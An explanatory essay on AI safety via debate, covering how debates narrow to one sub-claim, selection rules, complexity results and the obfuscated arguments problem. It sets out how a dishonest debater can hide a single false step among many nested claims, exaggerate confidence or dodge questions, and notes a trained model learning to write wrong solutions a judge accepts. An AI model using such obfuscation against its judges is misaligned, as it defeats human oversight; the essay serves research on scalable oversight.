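# Which Claims an AI Debater Should Be Made to Defend

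## How a debate comes to rest on a single claim

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work is too long or difficult for a person to check directly. Two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which has won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train such systems. Each debate is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and a system that plays many of them should learn whatever wins. The method therefore works only if honesty wins, which requires lies to be harder to sustain than to refute. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical question whose answer might vary by setting. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes this method, which relies on a judge, from another technique of the same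 name, in which several copies of a model discuss a question and then vote.

A judge might need the help when a document is long. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes the case of an AI system that writes legal contracts of several thousand pages. Even an expert lawyer would need a very long time to confirm that one contract does what the client wanted, and training requires verdicts on many. If a second system points to a few lines and explains what is wrong with them, the lawyer has only those lines to read. Software companies already face a version of this problem, because AI systems write code faster than people can review it. Using AI to do the review does not obviously solve it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company,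 which found no link between using AI for review and having less trouble keeping up.

A critic's objections may be mistaken or misleading in ways the judge cannot see. In a debate, the debater who gave the answer can therefore reply to the critic, and the two take turns until the dispute reaches something the judge can decide.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used a short form of debate to train a model at Google DeepMind. The model learned both to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, while a weaker model judged. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed high through much more training. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent,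 so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap left without one. The gain is modest, and the judge could read the whole solution along with a critique of at most 150 words. The harder case is an argument too long for the judge to read.

A developer can also keep using debate after training. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) suggest that the two systems continue debating with no person involved, and that the developer trust an answer as long as the opposing system points out no flaw in it.

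### The argument as a tree

The system that puts forward an answer and the argument for it is the claimant, and the system that disputes the argument is the challenger. (The technical papers usually name them Alice and Bob.) Suppose a claimant has written a change to a company's software and says that the change is safe to release. It offers four sub-claims in support:

- Claim 1: the change touches only the billing module.
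- Claim 2: the first test report is correct, meaning that the tests it describes ran on this version of the code and passed.
- Claim 3: the second test report is correct in the same sense.
- Claim 4: the third test report is correct in the same sense.

The release is safe if claim 1 is true and at least two of claims 2, 3 and 4 are true. A condition like this, which states how the truth of the larger claim depends on the truth of its sub-claims, is called a combining rule. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) require that all parties agree on the combining rule before the debate starts and that the rule be simple enough for a person to verify. If the challenger thought the rule should require all three test reports to be correct, the two sides would have to settle that before the debate.

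Rules for combining sub-claims differ in how much error they tolerate. Under the strictest rule, every sub-claim must be true, so one mistake overturns the conclusion. Li and colleagues contrast this with a majority rule, under which a modelling assumption in social science might count as justified if most published papers in the field support it. A few bad papers may then not change the result. The rule for the code release mixes the two, since the release is unsafe if claim 1 is false or if at least two test reports are false. Theorists use a number, the argument's sensitivity, to express how easily a few false sub-claims overturn its conclusion.

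Each sub-claim may need its own argument. To defend claim 1, the claimant might say that its list of changed files is complete, that every file on the list belongs to the billing module, and that no other module relies on the code in those files. Each of these depends on further claims, so the whole argument forms a tree, with the answer at the top and statements that the judge can check directly at the bottom. Recursion means continuing the debate on one selected sub-claim, which the claimant then breaks down in turn.

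*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) follows one such path through a code review. The challenger says a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The claimant traces the function step by step to show the value is right. The challenger disputes one step, a call to a software library, saying the library behaves differently. The claimant cites the library's documentation, and the challenger answers that the company's live system runs a version that doesn't match the documentation. The judge can now decide the debate by looking up the version, without understanding the rest of the code change.

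If every claim has *q* sub-claims and the tree has *d* levels below the answer, there are *q^d* statements at the bottom. With four sub-claims per claim, three levels give 64 statements and six levels give 4,096. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes debates in which the debaters follow a single branch and the human judge rules only on the last sub-problem, which is one statement however large the tree is. Irving and colleagues argue that with strong players, a single path is evidence about the whole tree, because a challenger that could have won on another branch would have chosen that branch.

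That reasoning depends on choosing a good branch. Suppose the change also alters the login service, which makes claim 1 false, but all three test reports are correct. The claimant loses if the debate comes to rest on claim 1, but if it comes to rest on claim 2, the judge confirms a correct test report, the claimant wins, and the company releases an unsafe change.

### Who picks, and by what criterion

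*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates between people, many of them about physics puzzles, in which one debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. When the debaters could write freely, the dishonest one often dodged requests to stay with one part of the argument, so the researchers adopted a stricter format. Each side supports its position with two to four claims and objects to the other side's argument, then decides which of the objections against it to concede and which to contest. The next round deals with one contested objection, though the rules leave open which one. Whoever wins that round wins the debate.

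They had no rule for choosing which objection to debate, so to be conservative they let the dishonest debater choose, presumably because a format that works under that handicap should also work under a milder one. The code release shows that the handicap is heavy. If an unsure challenger objects to claims 1 and 2, and only claim 1 is false, a dishonest claimant who can choose will steer the debate to claim 2.

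A selection rule therefore has to specify who picks the claim and by what criterion, and the two can vary separately. Suppose the challenger thinks claim 4, the third test report, has a 50% chance of being wrong and claim 1 has a 10% chance. If the criterion is the weakest step (the claim most likely to be false), the challenger picks claim 4. If the criterion is the deciding claim, or crux (the claim whose truth or falsity would change the final answer), the challenger picks claim 1. Claim 4 is not a crux because the release is safe without the third report as long as the other two are correct.

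In the original 2018 protocol, the challenger attacks the step it thinks is weakest. Li and colleagues have the challenger draw a sub-claim at random, with odds that depend on the combining rule and the claimant's assertions, not on any opinion about which sub-claims are false. In the prover-estimator debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the challenger first states its doubts by giving each sub-claim a probability, and the claimant then picks the sub-claim on which the debate continues. Another option is to have the debate rest on the deciding claim, no matter who has to find it.

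A debate can also narrow to a single claim without recursion. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies single-step checking, in which the claimant writes out every step of its argument at the start and the challenger points to one. The judge checks only that step, so the challenger still has to choose well.

### Comparing the rules

The hit rate of a selection rule is the probability that it selects a false claim when the argument is flawed. Suppose the claimant asserts all four claims about the code release and the rule picks one uniformly at random. If only claim 1 is false, the hit rate is 1/4. If claims 2 and 3 are false, it is 1/2. A challenger that can recognise a false claim and is free to choose it has a hit rate of 1 in both cases.

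In a deeper tree the hit rates multiply, because the debate must select a false claim at every level to end on one. With a hit rate of 1/4 at each of three levels, a debate exposes the flaw with probability 1/64. Catching the claimant would then take 64 debates on average, as many checks as going through every statement at the bottom of the tree. Following one branch therefore saves the judge time only if the selection rule finds false claims more often than choosing at random would. A hit rate of 1/2 at each level, for example, reduces the average to eight debates.

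The number of checks is a separate measure, since human time is usually among the most expensive things a developer pays for. Checks can be counted as the number of claims the judge examines. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a finer unit in their proofs about single-step checking, the number of bits the judge must read.

A rule that saves the judge work can create more for the debaters. With single-step checking, the judge checks only one step, but the claimant has to write out the whole argument. In a tree with three levels of sub-claims and four sub-claims to each claim, the claimant has to write 84 sub-claims (4 + 16 + 64), compared with 12 for recursion along one branch. For a large code change, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, the claimant would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. The challenger also has work to do, which under some rules includes finding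 the flaw.

The last question is how often a rule makes a good argument lose. Theorists want a debate to have soundness, meaning that wrong answers lose, and completeness, meaning that right answers win when defended honestly. If the change alters the login service, soundness requires that an honest challenger can defeat the claimant whatever the claimant says. If claim 1 is true and the test reports are correct, completeness requires that an honest claimant can win whatever the challenger says.

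Few procedures guarantee that a right answer wins or that a wrong answer loses, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) use probabilities instead. A right answer must win with probability at least *c*, which is above one half, and a wrong answer may win with probability at most *s*, which is below one half. Checking one of the four claims, drawn with equal odds, fails this test because the claimant wins with probability 3/4 when only claim 1 is false. If the claimant must survive three independent draws, that probability falls to 27/64, or about 42 percent, which passes.

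The claimant must defend its answer honestly, and having the right answer is not enough to meet this condition. Suppose the third test report is wrong and everything else is in order. The release is still safe, and an honest claimant asserts claims 1, 2 and 3 and concedes claim 4. The protocol of Li and colleagues allows this because the claimant labels each sub-claim true or false. A claimant that asserts all four claims has the right answer but loses if the debate comes to rest on claim 4, and completeness does not guarantee it a win.

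An honest claimant can also lose because the judge makes a mistake. Under the combining rule, misjudging one test report would not change the verdict on the release, but the same mistake decides a debate that rests on that report. Repeating the debate to catch more bad arguments makes these losses more likely. If the judge wrongly rejects a true claim one time in twenty, and a single rejection is enough for the claimant to lose, a sound argument fails 5 percent of the time after one debate and 14 percent after three.

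## Letting the opponent attack the step it thinks weakest

The original debate protocol lets the challenger choose which step to attack. Because the challenger loses the debate if that step is sound, it has an incentive to attack the one it thinks is most likely to be false. If one step in a million is false, a random check has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it, while a challenger that knows which step is false needs only one check.

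Under this rule, the judge does not have to decide which step matters, and a claimant cannot safely include a false step anywhere, because the challenger can attack any of them. If every step is true, the claimant loses nothing as long as the judge checks correctly.

Irving and colleagues explain the idea with a debate about where to go on vacation. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first debater replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither lists the beaches, prices and weather in both places. A debater that abandons its line of argument and proposes Hawaii instead loses, because Bali was already a good enough answer to Alaska.

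In the debates Irving and colleagues describe, one exposed flaw is enough to defeat a debater, however many good points it has made. In competitive debating between people, judges instead penalise a team that leaves any of its opponent's arguments unanswered. The AI debates need the harsher standard because each one follows a single line of argument. If a debater could lose one point and still win on the others, the judge would have to examine the others too.

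They expect some judges to find this unnatural. A judge who hears one moving point and one misleading one may go on believing the first. The standard also seems unfair to an argument that adds up many pieces of weak evidence, any of which could be wrong. As a remedy, they propose making debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the claimant has overstated it. They leave it to experiments to show whether people can judge such debates well.

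### How much a limited judge can decide

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, to study how hard a question a single line of argument can settle. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They put no limit on the debaters' computation.

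Working alone, this judge can solve only problems in the class P. If a debater gives it a solution to check, it can also settle problems in NP, such as whether a set of exams fits into a timetable without clashes. If two debaters can reply to each other for a polynomial number of turns, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE.

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, no matter how long it takes. A machine with *n* bits of memory can pass through 2^*n* different states before it repeats one, so even 100 bits allow about 10^30 steps. Finding perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns is in PSPACE, because a program can try every line of play in turn, reusing the same memory.

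The formal proof takes one line. By a standard theorem, any PSPACE problem can be written as a two-player game, which the debaters then play. The answer to the problem is yes if the first player can always reach a result that a quick check accepts, however the second player replies.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues sketch a longer version of the proof that shows what the debaters do. The claimant says that a program started in a certain state will reach the answer "yes" after 2^*m* steps.

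1. The claimant states what is in the program's memory halfway through.
2. The challenger picks the half of the run that it says is wrong.
3. The claimant states the memory at the midpoint of that half, and the challenger picks again.
4. After *m* rounds only one step is in dispute, and the judge runs it.

If the claim is false, at least one half must be false whatever midpoint the claimant gives, because two correct halves would mean the program really does get from the start to "yes". An honest challenger picks a false half. If the claim is true, an honest claimant gives the true midpoint every time, which leaves the challenger nothing false to pick. For a program with 100 bits of memory, a run of 10^30 steps takes about 100 rounds of 100 bits each, so the judge can follow the whole debate, roughly 10,000 bits, even though no existing computer could finish the computation.

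*Writeup* points out that debate of this kind can't go beyond PSPACE. A program could find the winner of any debate by searching all the possible transcripts, and it would need only enough memory for one transcript at a time.

Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and do not expect trained systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They conclude from the theory that debate could, in principle, supervise work beyond what the judge can evaluate alone.

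### Halving a disputed computation

The halving method is older than AI debate. In *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), Canetti, Riva and Rothblum considered a client with a weak computer that sends a program to several servers and may get different answers back. Their protocol gives the client the correct answer as long as at least one server is honest. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the computation's length, so doubling the computation adds only about one round. Their prototype, Quin, handles ordinary Windows programs, and they found it practical on commercial cloud servers.

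Some blockchains now settle disputes this way. Optimism makes software for networks that process transactions outside Ethereum, a blockchain where computation is expensive, and then report the results to it. Under the rules in Optimism's *Fault Dispute Game*, a player posts a claim about the state of the network and others can dispute it. The players repeatedly halve the sequence of blocks (batches of transactions) until they find the one block on which they disagree. They then do the same with the instructions a computer executes to process that block, until one instruction remains. To keep the claims short, each one contains only a hash, a fingerprint of the machine's entire state. A program on Ethereum executes the remaining instruction and compares the result with the claim.

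A claim in this game is rejected if even one counter-claim against it goes unrefuted, which is the one-flaw standard of Irving and colleagues in another setting. By default, Optimism allows 73 levels, enough to pick out one position among roughly 9 × 10^21. Each step down takes a move that requires a deposit, and a dispute that reaches the last level ties up about 691 ETH, Ethereum's currency, across the two sides.

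An honest challenger on Optimism runs the program itself, compares its fingerprints with the claimant's, and moves towards the first place they differ. It doesn't need to judge which step looks weakest, so its hit rate is 1 at every level. A debater reviewing a legal contract has no correct copy to compare it with, so it must recognise a bad clause on its merits.

Irving and colleagues noticed that randomness causes another difficulty in their own protocol. If each step of a simulation involves some randomness, a dishonest claimant can choose the random outcomes. For example, it could report that twenty coin tosses all came up heads. The probability of this is about one in a million, but each toss is plausible, so the challenger has no single step to attack. Human judgement is similarly random, since two lawyers may disagree about the same clause.

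### Checking one step of a complete argument

The proof for PSPACE also requires a lot of work from the honest side. To know which half of a computation with 10^30 steps is false, the challenger has to know the true state at the midpoint, and in general it can learn that only by running the computation, which real AI systems can't do. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore looked for protocols in which an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. They call this doubly-efficient debate because the work has to be feasible for the honest debaters and far smaller for the judge.

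One of their protocols still uses halving, and the judge's work in it grows with the amount of memory the computation needs. Single-step checking removes that dependence, because the claimant writes out the whole computation and the judge looks only at the disputed step. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. If the claimant's answer is wrong, at least one step must fail to follow from the earlier ones, and the challenger can find it by going through the steps in order, which takes about as long as doing the computation. If the answer and all the steps are right, any step the challenger picks will pass.

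*Debate is efficient with your time* puts a figure on the judge's reading. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the debate query complexity of a question as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to be sure of deciding it correctly. They describe the computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each turn two input bits into one output bit. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. The claimant writes down the value of every gate, and the challenger names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge knows how the circuit is wired and reads three things:

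- the number of the gate the challenger has named, which takes log2(*s*) bits if there are *s* gates;
- the value the claimant gave for that gate, which is 1 bit;
- the values of its two inputs, which are 2 bits.

The judge reads log2(*s*) + 3 bits in total, where *s* is the number of gates. For a circuit with 2^20 (1,048,576) gates, that is 23 bits, 20 of which only identify the gate the challenger named. If that gate is an AND gate with inputs 1 and 0 and the claimant gave its value as 1, the claimant loses. If the claimant fills in every gate correctly but announces the wrong answer, the challenger names the final gate.

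No protocol can do much better. A judge who reads *k* bits, choosing each one based on those before it, can reach fewer than 2^*k* different positions across all possible debates. If the answer depends on all *n* input bits, a judge who reads fewer than log2(*n*) bits will never read some of them in any debate, and so will get some cases wrong. Letting the judge choose at random which bits to read, and accepting a wrong verdict up to a third of the time, lowers this minimum by at most 3 bits.

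A recursive debate instead starts at the answer and follows the dispute down the circuit one gate at a time. The judge reads at most one bit for each level of the circuit, plus one. For a circuit of a million gates, single-step checking requires the judge to read 23 bits, while a recursive debate requires up to 21 bits if the gates are arranged in 20 levels and up to 1,025 if they are arranged in 1,024 levels. Single-step checking saves the judge the most reading when the argument is a long chain in which each step depends on the one before.

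To achieve this saving, the claimant must write out more than a million values, and an honest challenger may have to go through all of them to find the error. Debate query complexity doesn't include either kind of work. The 23 bits are also a poor guide to how much a person would read in a debate held in ordinary language, where checking one step of a contract might require reading several paragraphs to learn what its terms mean.

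Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that a judge can decide every problem in PSPACE by reading a number of bits proportional to log2(*n*), where *n* is the length of the input. The debaters hold an ordinary debate, the claimant then writes out the judge's own reasoning about it as a circuit, and the challenger points to one gate. The paper gives a figure of around 20 queries for a million-bit input, but this leaves out the constant of proportionality. For the same input, the formula gives about 43 bits if the judge's reasoning takes *n*^2 gates and about 63 if it takes *n*^3, both still tiny compared with the input.

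The constants matter much more when the judge has to rely on human opinion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) give the example of a researcher who asks an AI system to review the studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The system excludes one study because of its methods, and estimates that 75 percent of people would agree that the methods are clearly flawed. If the challenger disputes that estimate, the question goes to human raters, and the claimant wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75 percent. The two debaters generate the random numbers jointly, to stop a dishonest claimant from picking favorable ones. A right answer then wins at least 60 percent of the time and a wrong one at most 40 percent, and repeating the debate widens the gap.

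The number of ratings in this version depends on the square of *K*, not on the length of the argument. *K* measures how much a small shift in the raters' opinions can change the final answer. When *K* is 1, shifting the raters' probabilities by one percentage point moves the probability of the final answer by at most one point. Even then, the published protocol needs roughly 20 million ratings of the disputed step, though a tighter proof would presumably lower that figure. But *K* can be as large as the number of steps, and the protocol offers no real saving unless *K* is well below the square root of the number of steps, or 1,000 for a million steps.

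### Whether the second debater is necessary

Interactive proofs, a set of methods from cryptography, let a weak checker test the work of one powerful, untrusted prover. A judge could use them to question a claimant without a challenger, but the strongest of these methods work only for tasks with an exact mathematical definition. They fail when the task depends on a black box such as human judgement.

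Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that when an answer rests on many human judgements and changes if any one of them is wrong, a judge who hears from a single debater has to verify them all. If an opponent picks one to dispute, the judge can verify just that one. Contracts and laws are fragile in this way, and misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. The opponent saves the judge almost all of the work on such arguments, which is the best reason for letting it choose the step.

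Chen and colleagues nevertheless try to avoid debate, because they doubt two of its assumptions, that the debaters are equally able and that one of them is truthful. Irving and colleagues answer the first doubt by pointing out that a developer can use the same model for both sides. Equal ability doesn't settle the second, because hiding an error may be easier than finding one. Even the 2023 protocols apply only to arguments that a person with enough time could verify by reading every step. An advanced system may reach some of its conclusions in ways that it cannot write out as steps a person could check.

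Chen and colleagues propose an alternative for robust answers, meaning those that stay the same even if a small fraction of the judgements are wrong. The checker can then test a sample of the judgements without a challenger. If the answer can survive errors in 1 percent of them, their most efficient protocol needs on the order of 100 checks. They argue that people should want this robustness anyway, because human judgement often errs, and that one way to get it is to ask several people the same question and take the majority view. When an answer is not robust, as in a contract that a single comma can spoil, their result for robust computations does not apply.

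### What happened when people debated

All these proofs assume that claims are precise and that a claimant has to defend whichever step the challenger picks. Neither was true of the debates between people that a team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019. As *Writeup* describes, the team settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that call for a good grasp of physics but little mathematics. In one of them, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it is floating in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level goes down, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. (It stays the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water.)

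The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after reading a debate for at most ten minutes. They chose such a high threshold because they were looking for a clear and systematic advantage for honesty, and because a small statistical edge would have taken much longer to measure.

The early debates, in which people wrote whatever they liked in short messages, did not meet this standard. The first judges were crowd workers, who tended to rush. The team then used very able and motivated judges, who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the results were still unreliable.

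Debaters could evade questions about weak steps in their arguments. In a debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The other debater avoided answering by asking what varying density meant and adding a question of its own. Judges found it hard to keep track of which objections had been answered, and the two sides often just repeated the most persuasive parts of their case. An honest debater gained little from knowing the weakest step in its opponent's argument, because it couldn't make the debate focus on that step.

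A small 2018 experiment had already shown that committing a liar to one answer helps the honest debater. Irving and colleagues had two programs argue about which digit a handwritten image showed, while a third judged from six pixels that the debaters took turns revealing. The honest side won 88.9 percent of the time when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, but 74.4 percent when the liar could adapt its lie during the debate because any wrong verdict counted as a win.

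Some dishonest debaters in the physics debates also divided the problem misleadingly and then made only true claims about the parts. The flaw in such an argument is in how the claims fit together, so the opponent has no false claim to attack. The structured format the team adopted next therefore lets debaters object to an argument's structure as well as to individual claims.

In each round, both debaters write their arguments at the same time, in at most 250 characters, and then have another 250 characters for objections. A debater that concedes an objection must accept it as part of its own argument. The judge is told to assume that one debater is entirely honest, so it only has to look for evidence of a lie, which is easier than weighing two long cases against each other. The rounds continue until they reach a fixed limit or neither debater contests anything.

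A sample debate about prime numbers shows how the format narrows a dispute. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. To support this, it claims that five of them are no greater than 10, and the honest debater objects that only four are. In the next round the dishonest debater claims that there are two primes between 5 and 10, and the honest one objects that there is only one. The judge then checks the few numbers in that range and finds that only 7 is prime.

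Even this dispute depends on whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If it does, the range contains two primes and the claim is true, but the argument as a whole then counts 5 twice. The honest debater had to get its opponent to commit to a meaning before it could tell which part to attack. The team introduced a way to question earlier copies of a debater for this purpose.

The same problem was worse in the physics debates. One debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. The displacement does increase if "the iceberg" means only the remaining ice, but the water spills over only if the displacement of the whole object, including the air, has increased. Whichever claim the honest debater attacked, its opponent could choose the meaning that made that claim true.

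The team's conservative choice, to let the dishonest debater pick among the contested objections, departs from the 2018 rule less than it might seem to. An honest debater that is sure where the flaw lies can raise only that objection. The dishonest debater must then concede the point, contest it, or turn to one of its own objections to the honest debater's argument, where it would be attacking a true claim. The handicap matters when the honest debater is unsure and also raises mistaken objections, as in the code release. In a harder case from the physics debates, the honest debater was fairly sure that an argument about water pressure was wrong but could not point to any flaw in it.

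## Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

The honest debater who could not fault the argument about water pressure faced a general problem. To attack the weakest step, a challenger needs some idea of which step it is, and a dishonest claimant can often build an argument that gives no clue. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) called this the obfuscated arguments problem. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but the error comes from a few false steps among very many, and neither knows which steps they are.

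Using the same model for both debaters doesn't help, because the claimant couldn't find the flaw either. Researchers already knew that perfect play in a debate could require more computation than any real debater has. Barnes and Christiano then found that people debating in ordinary language could often create this problem with arguments that looked much like honest ones.

### A number with a hidden factor

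Computers can quickly test whether a number is prime, but no published method lets an ordinary computer quickly find the factors of a product of two very large primes. Suppose a claimant says that such a product is prime. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe how it could defend this claim by splitting the possible factors into intervals and saying that none of the intervals contains a factor. For 91, the intervals only need to cover the numbers from 2 to 9, because any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root. If the claimant said that 91 has no factor from 2 to 5 and none from 6 to 9, a challenger would see at once that the second claim is false, because 7 is a factor.

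For a 600-digit number, both debaters can learn from the quick test that a factor exists, but not where it is. The challenger picks an interval, the claimant splits it into smaller ones, and they repeat this until one candidate is left for the judge to test by division. To pick an interval that contains a factor every time, the challenger would have to be able to factor the number. If it guesses instead, it will almost certainly end on a number that is not a factor, and the claimant will win.

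### Splitting a false claim in two

Barnes and Christiano also give a construction in formal logic that starts from any false claim F. In their notation, A ⇒ F means "if A, then F", which logicians count as false only when A is true and F is false. The claimant picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true and offers two sub-claims:

- Claim 1: A
- Claim 2: A ⇒ F

If both claims were true, F would have to be true, so the argument has the right form. Since F is false, exactly one of the claims is false. It is claim 1 if A is false and claim 2 if A is true.

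Suppose both debaters know that a software release has a single fault, equally likely to be in the login service or the billing module. F is "the release is safe" and A is "the login service has no fault". If the fault is in the login service, A is false. If it is in the billing module, A is true, but the release is still unsafe, so claim 2 is false. The challenger has an even chance of attacking the wrong claim.

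Whichever claim the challenger picks, the claimant can split it again. To defend claim 1, it chooses another statement, B, that also has a 50% chance of being true:

- Claim 1.1: B ⇒ A
- Claim 1.2: (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

To defend claim 2, it does the same with a statement C:

- Claim 2.1: C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- Claim 2.2: (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Suppose A is true. Claims 1.1 and 1.2 are then true, because both end in A. A ⇒ F is false, and whether claim 2.1 or claim 2.2 is false depends on C. If C is true, claim 2.1 is false because it leads from something true to something false, and claim 2.2 is true because its "if" part is false. If C is false, claim 2.1 is true and claim 2.2 is false.

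Now suppose A is false. Then A ⇒ F is true, and so are claims 2.1 and 2.2, because A ⇒ F is the conclusion of both. If B is true, claim 1.1 is false and claim 1.2 is true. If B is false, claim 1.1 is true and claim 1.2 is false.

| A | B | C | The only false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | either | true | 2.1 |
| true | either | false | 2.2 |
| false | true | either | 1.1 |
| false | false | either | 1.2 |

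Each row has a probability of 1/4 if A, B and C are independent, so the challenger has no reason to prefer any of the four claims. The claimant can repeat the move any number of times, replacing each claim X with Y ⇒ X and (Y ⇒ X) ⇒ X, where Y is a new statement. If X is true, both replacements are true. If X is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on Y. If the starting claim is false, then after *d* levels exactly one of the 2^*d* statements at the bottom is false, which is one in 1,024 at depth 10.

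The debate follows a single branch, so the claimant needs to think of only ten statements, one for each level. The challenger has a 1/2 chance of choosing correctly at each level, so it would need 1,024 debates on average to catch the claimant. A challenger in this position can do no better than guess at random, as Shah and colleagues note, so being free to choose the weakest step doesn't help it.

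The construction is artificial. By the tenth level the claims are deeply nested conditionals, and a judge could rule on one only by finding out whether statements like A and B are true. Barnes and Christiano therefore describe a looser method for ordinary debates. The claimant looks for a sub-claim that is probably true if the claimant's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim must sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge accepts it. The claimant then defends the sub-claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the claimant is either defending something true or has made so many false assumptions that it can easily support a false conclusion.

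Researchers wrote arguments of this kind for physics questions about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, and as far as they could tell, they could have done so for every physics question they were studying. They saw no easy way to find the flaws apart from reading every claim. At the early branches, nothing suggested which half of the argument contained the mistake.

### What the judge sees

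A judge could decide that a claimant loses whenever its opponent says it is sure there is a flaw, even if the opponent can't locate it. Obfuscated arguments would then fail, but so would many sound ones, because a dishonest challenger can say this about any long argument. Barnes made a similar point in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). A judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but completeness is difficult because some of those arguments are honest.

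It is hard for a judge to tell an honest argument from an obfuscated one. In both cases, one debater says a long, complicated argument is unlikely to contain a mistake, and the other says a mistake is likely but can't say where. Every step of an honest argument is true, but so is almost every step of an obfuscated one. If an argument has 1,024 statements and one is false, a judge who checks ten at random has about a 1% chance of finding it, and would need to check 512 for an even chance.

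Barnes and Christiano also drew up honest arguments for some of the physics questions. These were long too, each with about 30 claims when less than half of it had been written out. The debaters' largest disagreement about a claim at the bottom of an argument was between near certainty and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. Such small differences add up over a long argument. If an argument depends on 30 independent steps, the chance that all of them are true is only 29% when each is 96% likely, but 97% when each is 99.9% likely.

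Letting debaters state probabilities also gives them a way to win by exaggerating. Suppose a dishonest debater says a claim is 99.99% likely to be true when the honest figure is 98%. Such claims will turn out to be true 98% of the time, and each time the dishonest debater's figure will have been closer than the honest one. Barnes and Christiano responded with a scoring method under which honest probabilities score highest on average, but their improved rules still did not solve the obfuscated arguments problem.

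An honest debater can't always avoid the problem by giving a shorter argument. Experts often know an answer from experience or intuition, and to convince a layperson they have to replace each intuition with many explicit steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes the same difficulty for AI systems. A language model may have learned shortcuts that answer a question in a few steps, while an argument that people could check might be as long as all the text in its training data.

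Suppose the claimant's reasoning takes 1,000 steps, and explaining each of them to a person takes another 1,000. Single-step checking would require the claimant to write out a million steps. With recursion it writes 2,000, half for its own reasoning and half to explain the one step that the challenger disputes. But if the claimant fills its reasoning with answers that neither model can verify, the challenger needs all 1,000 steps explained to find the false one, which brings the total back to about a million.

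Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if following branches at random would probably expose a flaw. An argument of 20 steps passes this test, because finding a single false step takes 20 random checks on average. A longer argument also passes if its conclusion stays true unless many of its steps are false, as with the robust answers that Chen and colleagues check by sampling. A long argument fails the test if a single false step can overturn its conclusion.

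In complexity theory terms, this greatly limits debate. If the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, the set of problems a judge can settle shrinks from PSPACE to a class called MA. For problems in MA, a claimant can write down a proof short enough for a quick judge to check with the help of random numbers. Barnes and Christiano still thought debate might verify arguments too large for an unaided person to understand, but they believed many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither small enough nor robust enough.

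### Whether the structure gives the argument away

The factoring argument looks suspicious, because nobody would show that a number is prime by listing intervals. An honest debater could point out that finding a factor is known to be very hard, so failing to find one proves little. Mathematicians can check the steps of the honest side's argument, a proof that the primality test works, so if nobody finds a mistake in it, there probably isn't one. Barnes and Christiano agree, and don't think the factoring example would defeat debate in practice.

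One reader of Barnes and Christiano's report suggested that whenever an honest debater suspects obfuscation, it should start a debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. The reply was that this is the obvious next step, but the judge needs to hear a reason, and the honest debater may not have one it can explain. A physicist who has worked on many similar problems might only be able to say that this way of setting up the problem feels messy. Barnes and Christiano add that mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years, so even experts don't always notice that something is wrong.

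An argument's fragility might also count against it. Li and colleagues think people should be very suspicious of a conclusion that rests on many uncertain human judgements and would change if one of them did. For example, a claimant might say that exactly 50 of 99 papers support the conclusion. But the honest physics arguments had a similar weakness, since a mistake in any one of their many claims could have undermined the whole argument.

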